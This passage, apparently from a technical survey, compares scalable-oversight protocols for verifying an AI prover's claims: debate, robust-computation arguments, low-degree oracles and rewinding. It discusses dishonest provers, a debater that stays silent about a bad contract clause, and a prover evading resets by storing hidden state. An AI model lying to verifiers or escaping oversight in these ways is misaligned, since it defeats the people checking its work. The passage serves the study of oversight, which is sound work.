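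An honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the claim gets split. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/4,096. The estimator has to be accurate enough to keep a dishonest prover's gains below this minimum. Its computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. The method therefore suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time.

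An unstable argument loses even if it is correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because the protocol gives no answer instead of a wrong one. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it. UK AISI lists two other open problems. The debaters can no longer offer counterarguments, and an honest prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pick.

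### Keeping one prover

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues returned to a single prover. They call a computation ε-*robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether at least 90% of a million chatbot replies were polite, with a person as the judge of politeness. If 95% were polite, wrong answers about 1% of the replies can't change the result.

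Their argument system builds on Kilian's protocol:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and commits to the list with a hash.
2. It proves that it knows a list that matches the hash and leads to the claimed result. This step doesn't involve the oracle, because the answers in the list are ordinary data.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random places in the list. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

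If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers in the list must be wrong, since otherwise robustness would guarantee the true result. For ε = 0.01, the verifier checks 200 answers, and the chance of missing every wrong answer is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. About 1,400 checks would reduce that chance to one in a million. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the list, so a computation with a billion queries needs no more checks than one with a million.

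Later questions can depend on earlier answers, so one wrong answer may change everything after it. An answer therefore counts as wrong only if it incorrectly answers the question next to it in the list.

A second protocol is a proof in the strict sense. It replaces the hash with proofs of proximity and uses GKR to show that the prover computed the selected questions correctly. This takes the verifier more time. For a million queries and ε = 0.01, its work is at least proportional to 10,000 times the circuit's depth.

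Instead of robustness, the third protocol assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, which the verifier can query at any point of a finite field. Barbara and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to such oracles, because two different low-degree polynomials differ at almost every point.

Suppose the oracle is O(z) = z² modulo 97 and a computation queries it at 3 and 5. The prover commits to one polynomial for the queries, G(i) = 2i + 1, and one for the answers, F(i) = (2i + 1)². It then proves that these queries and answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier draws a random number, say 10, and the prover reveals G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 53. The verifier queries the oracle at 21 and also gets 53. To claim that the answer at 5 is 26 instead of 25, the prover would have to commit to a different polynomial, such as F(i) + i − 1, which equals 62 at i = 10, so the check would fail. In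 a large enough field, the verifier needs only one oracle query, however many the computation makes.

The verifier can check a claim against a database if someone trustworthy computes the database's low-degree extension at a random point in the field. It can't use a human judge this way, because a random point doesn't correspond to any question a person could read.

### Rewinding the prover

A verifier that runs the prover model on its own machine can save the model's state and restore it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this instead of a hash. The prover prepares an encoded version of its list but doesn't send it. The verifier asks about one position in the encoded list, resets the prover to its state before the question, and asks about another. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the prover can do no better than if it had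 fixed its list in advance.

The protocol needs no cryptography and withstands provers with unlimited computing power. It fails if the model can store information somewhere that the reset doesn't erase.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The verifier needed only about 76 queries, even for a computation that made 67 million, and the soundness error was 2^−40. If a computation tolerated only 1% wrong answers (ε = 0.01), reaching the same soundness error would take about 2,800 queries, so the tested computations must have tolerated a much larger share. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation when the computation made about seven million queries, and at 67 million it took an eighth of the time.

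### Which assumptions are easier to accept

| Protocol | Provers | Queries to the oracle | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | 2 | a fixed number | one debater is honest and can follow the whole computation |
| Argument for robust computations | 1 | 2/ε | ε-robustness, a secure hash function |
| Proof for robust computations | 1 | about 1/ε for each level of dependent questions | ε-robustness |
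| Argument for low-degree oracles | 1 | 1 | a low-degree oracle, a hard lattice problem |
| Rewinding | 1 | about 1/ε | ε-robustness, a prover that the verifier can fully reset |

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models with proper incentives to argue against each other, and that at least one of them must tell the truth. They say even the 2018 proposal acknowledged that debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. For example, if both models miss a bad clause in a contract, or the second model stays silent about it, the contract passes. In doubly-efficient debate, people judge disputes only during training. Afterwards, users trust the first model's answer unless the second one objects.

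Requiring robustness avoids this trust but excludes the contract, because a single wrong answer can change whether all 10,000 clauses are acceptable. Redundancy wouldn't help here, although Chen and colleagues suggest it could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority. If five people judge each clause, three wrong answers out of 50,000 can still make a bad clause look good, and asking more people hardly changes this fraction. The verifier would need tens of thousands of queries, more than one per clause, while debate can settle the same claim with one query.

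The question about polite replies suits a single prover better, although it isn't always robust either. If exactly 90% of the replies were polite, one wrong answer would change the result. The July protocols require robustness for every input, while Guan and colleagues require it only for the input being checked. Even when the share is near 90%, a prover is unlikely to pass with more than about 1% of its answers wrong, so an accepted proof still indicates that at least 89% of the replies were polite. This takes 300 judgments at 95% confidence. Without a prover, estimating the share to within one percentage point takes about 18,000 judgments by Hoeffding's inequality.

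The saving depends on a prover that can predict the judge. The prover has to supply all million answers, and asking a person for each one would remove the saving. If an honest prover gets only 0.5% of them wrong, 300 checks will reveal an error 78% of the time, and the verifier will then reject a true claim. The July protocols also treat the judge as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for judges whose answers vary, but they too assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately.

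All the single-prover protocols also require a description of the computation. The verifier needs it to determine which questions to ask the judge and how to combine the answers, even if it lacks the resources to carry out the computation itself. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody knows how to perform the task.

### One question at a time

Doubly-efficient debate and the single-prover protocols certify that a computation with access to O gives a certain result on one input x. Prover–estimator debate gives a weaker guarantee about any single question, because its guarantee is an average over questions drawn from some distribution. If training reaches a suitable equilibrium, the prover answers all but a small fraction of these questions correctly.

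A claim about every prompt can be written as one huge computation that queries a human judge about the network's reply to each prompt. The claim isn't robust, because one bad reply makes it false. A single-prover protocol with ε = 0.01 could show only that at most about 1% of the prompts lead to bad replies. Testing 300 random prompts and finding no bad replies shows the same with 95% confidence, without a prover that runs the network on every prompt.

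In a debate, the second debater could refute the claim by naming one bad prompt, and a single judgment would be enough to decide the debate. But the second debater would first have to find that prompt, which can be as hard as finding a factor of x. If neither debater can find it, the first debater wins even though the claim is false.

Prover–estimator debate would protect the judge in that case, but it gives an honest prover almost no reward for a true claim of this kind. Such a claim depends on all of its subclaims, so ρ equals q, and the guaranteed reward is less than one divided by the number of prompts. For 2^100 prompts, the estimator would need more than 2^200 steps to keep a dishonest prover's gains below that reward.
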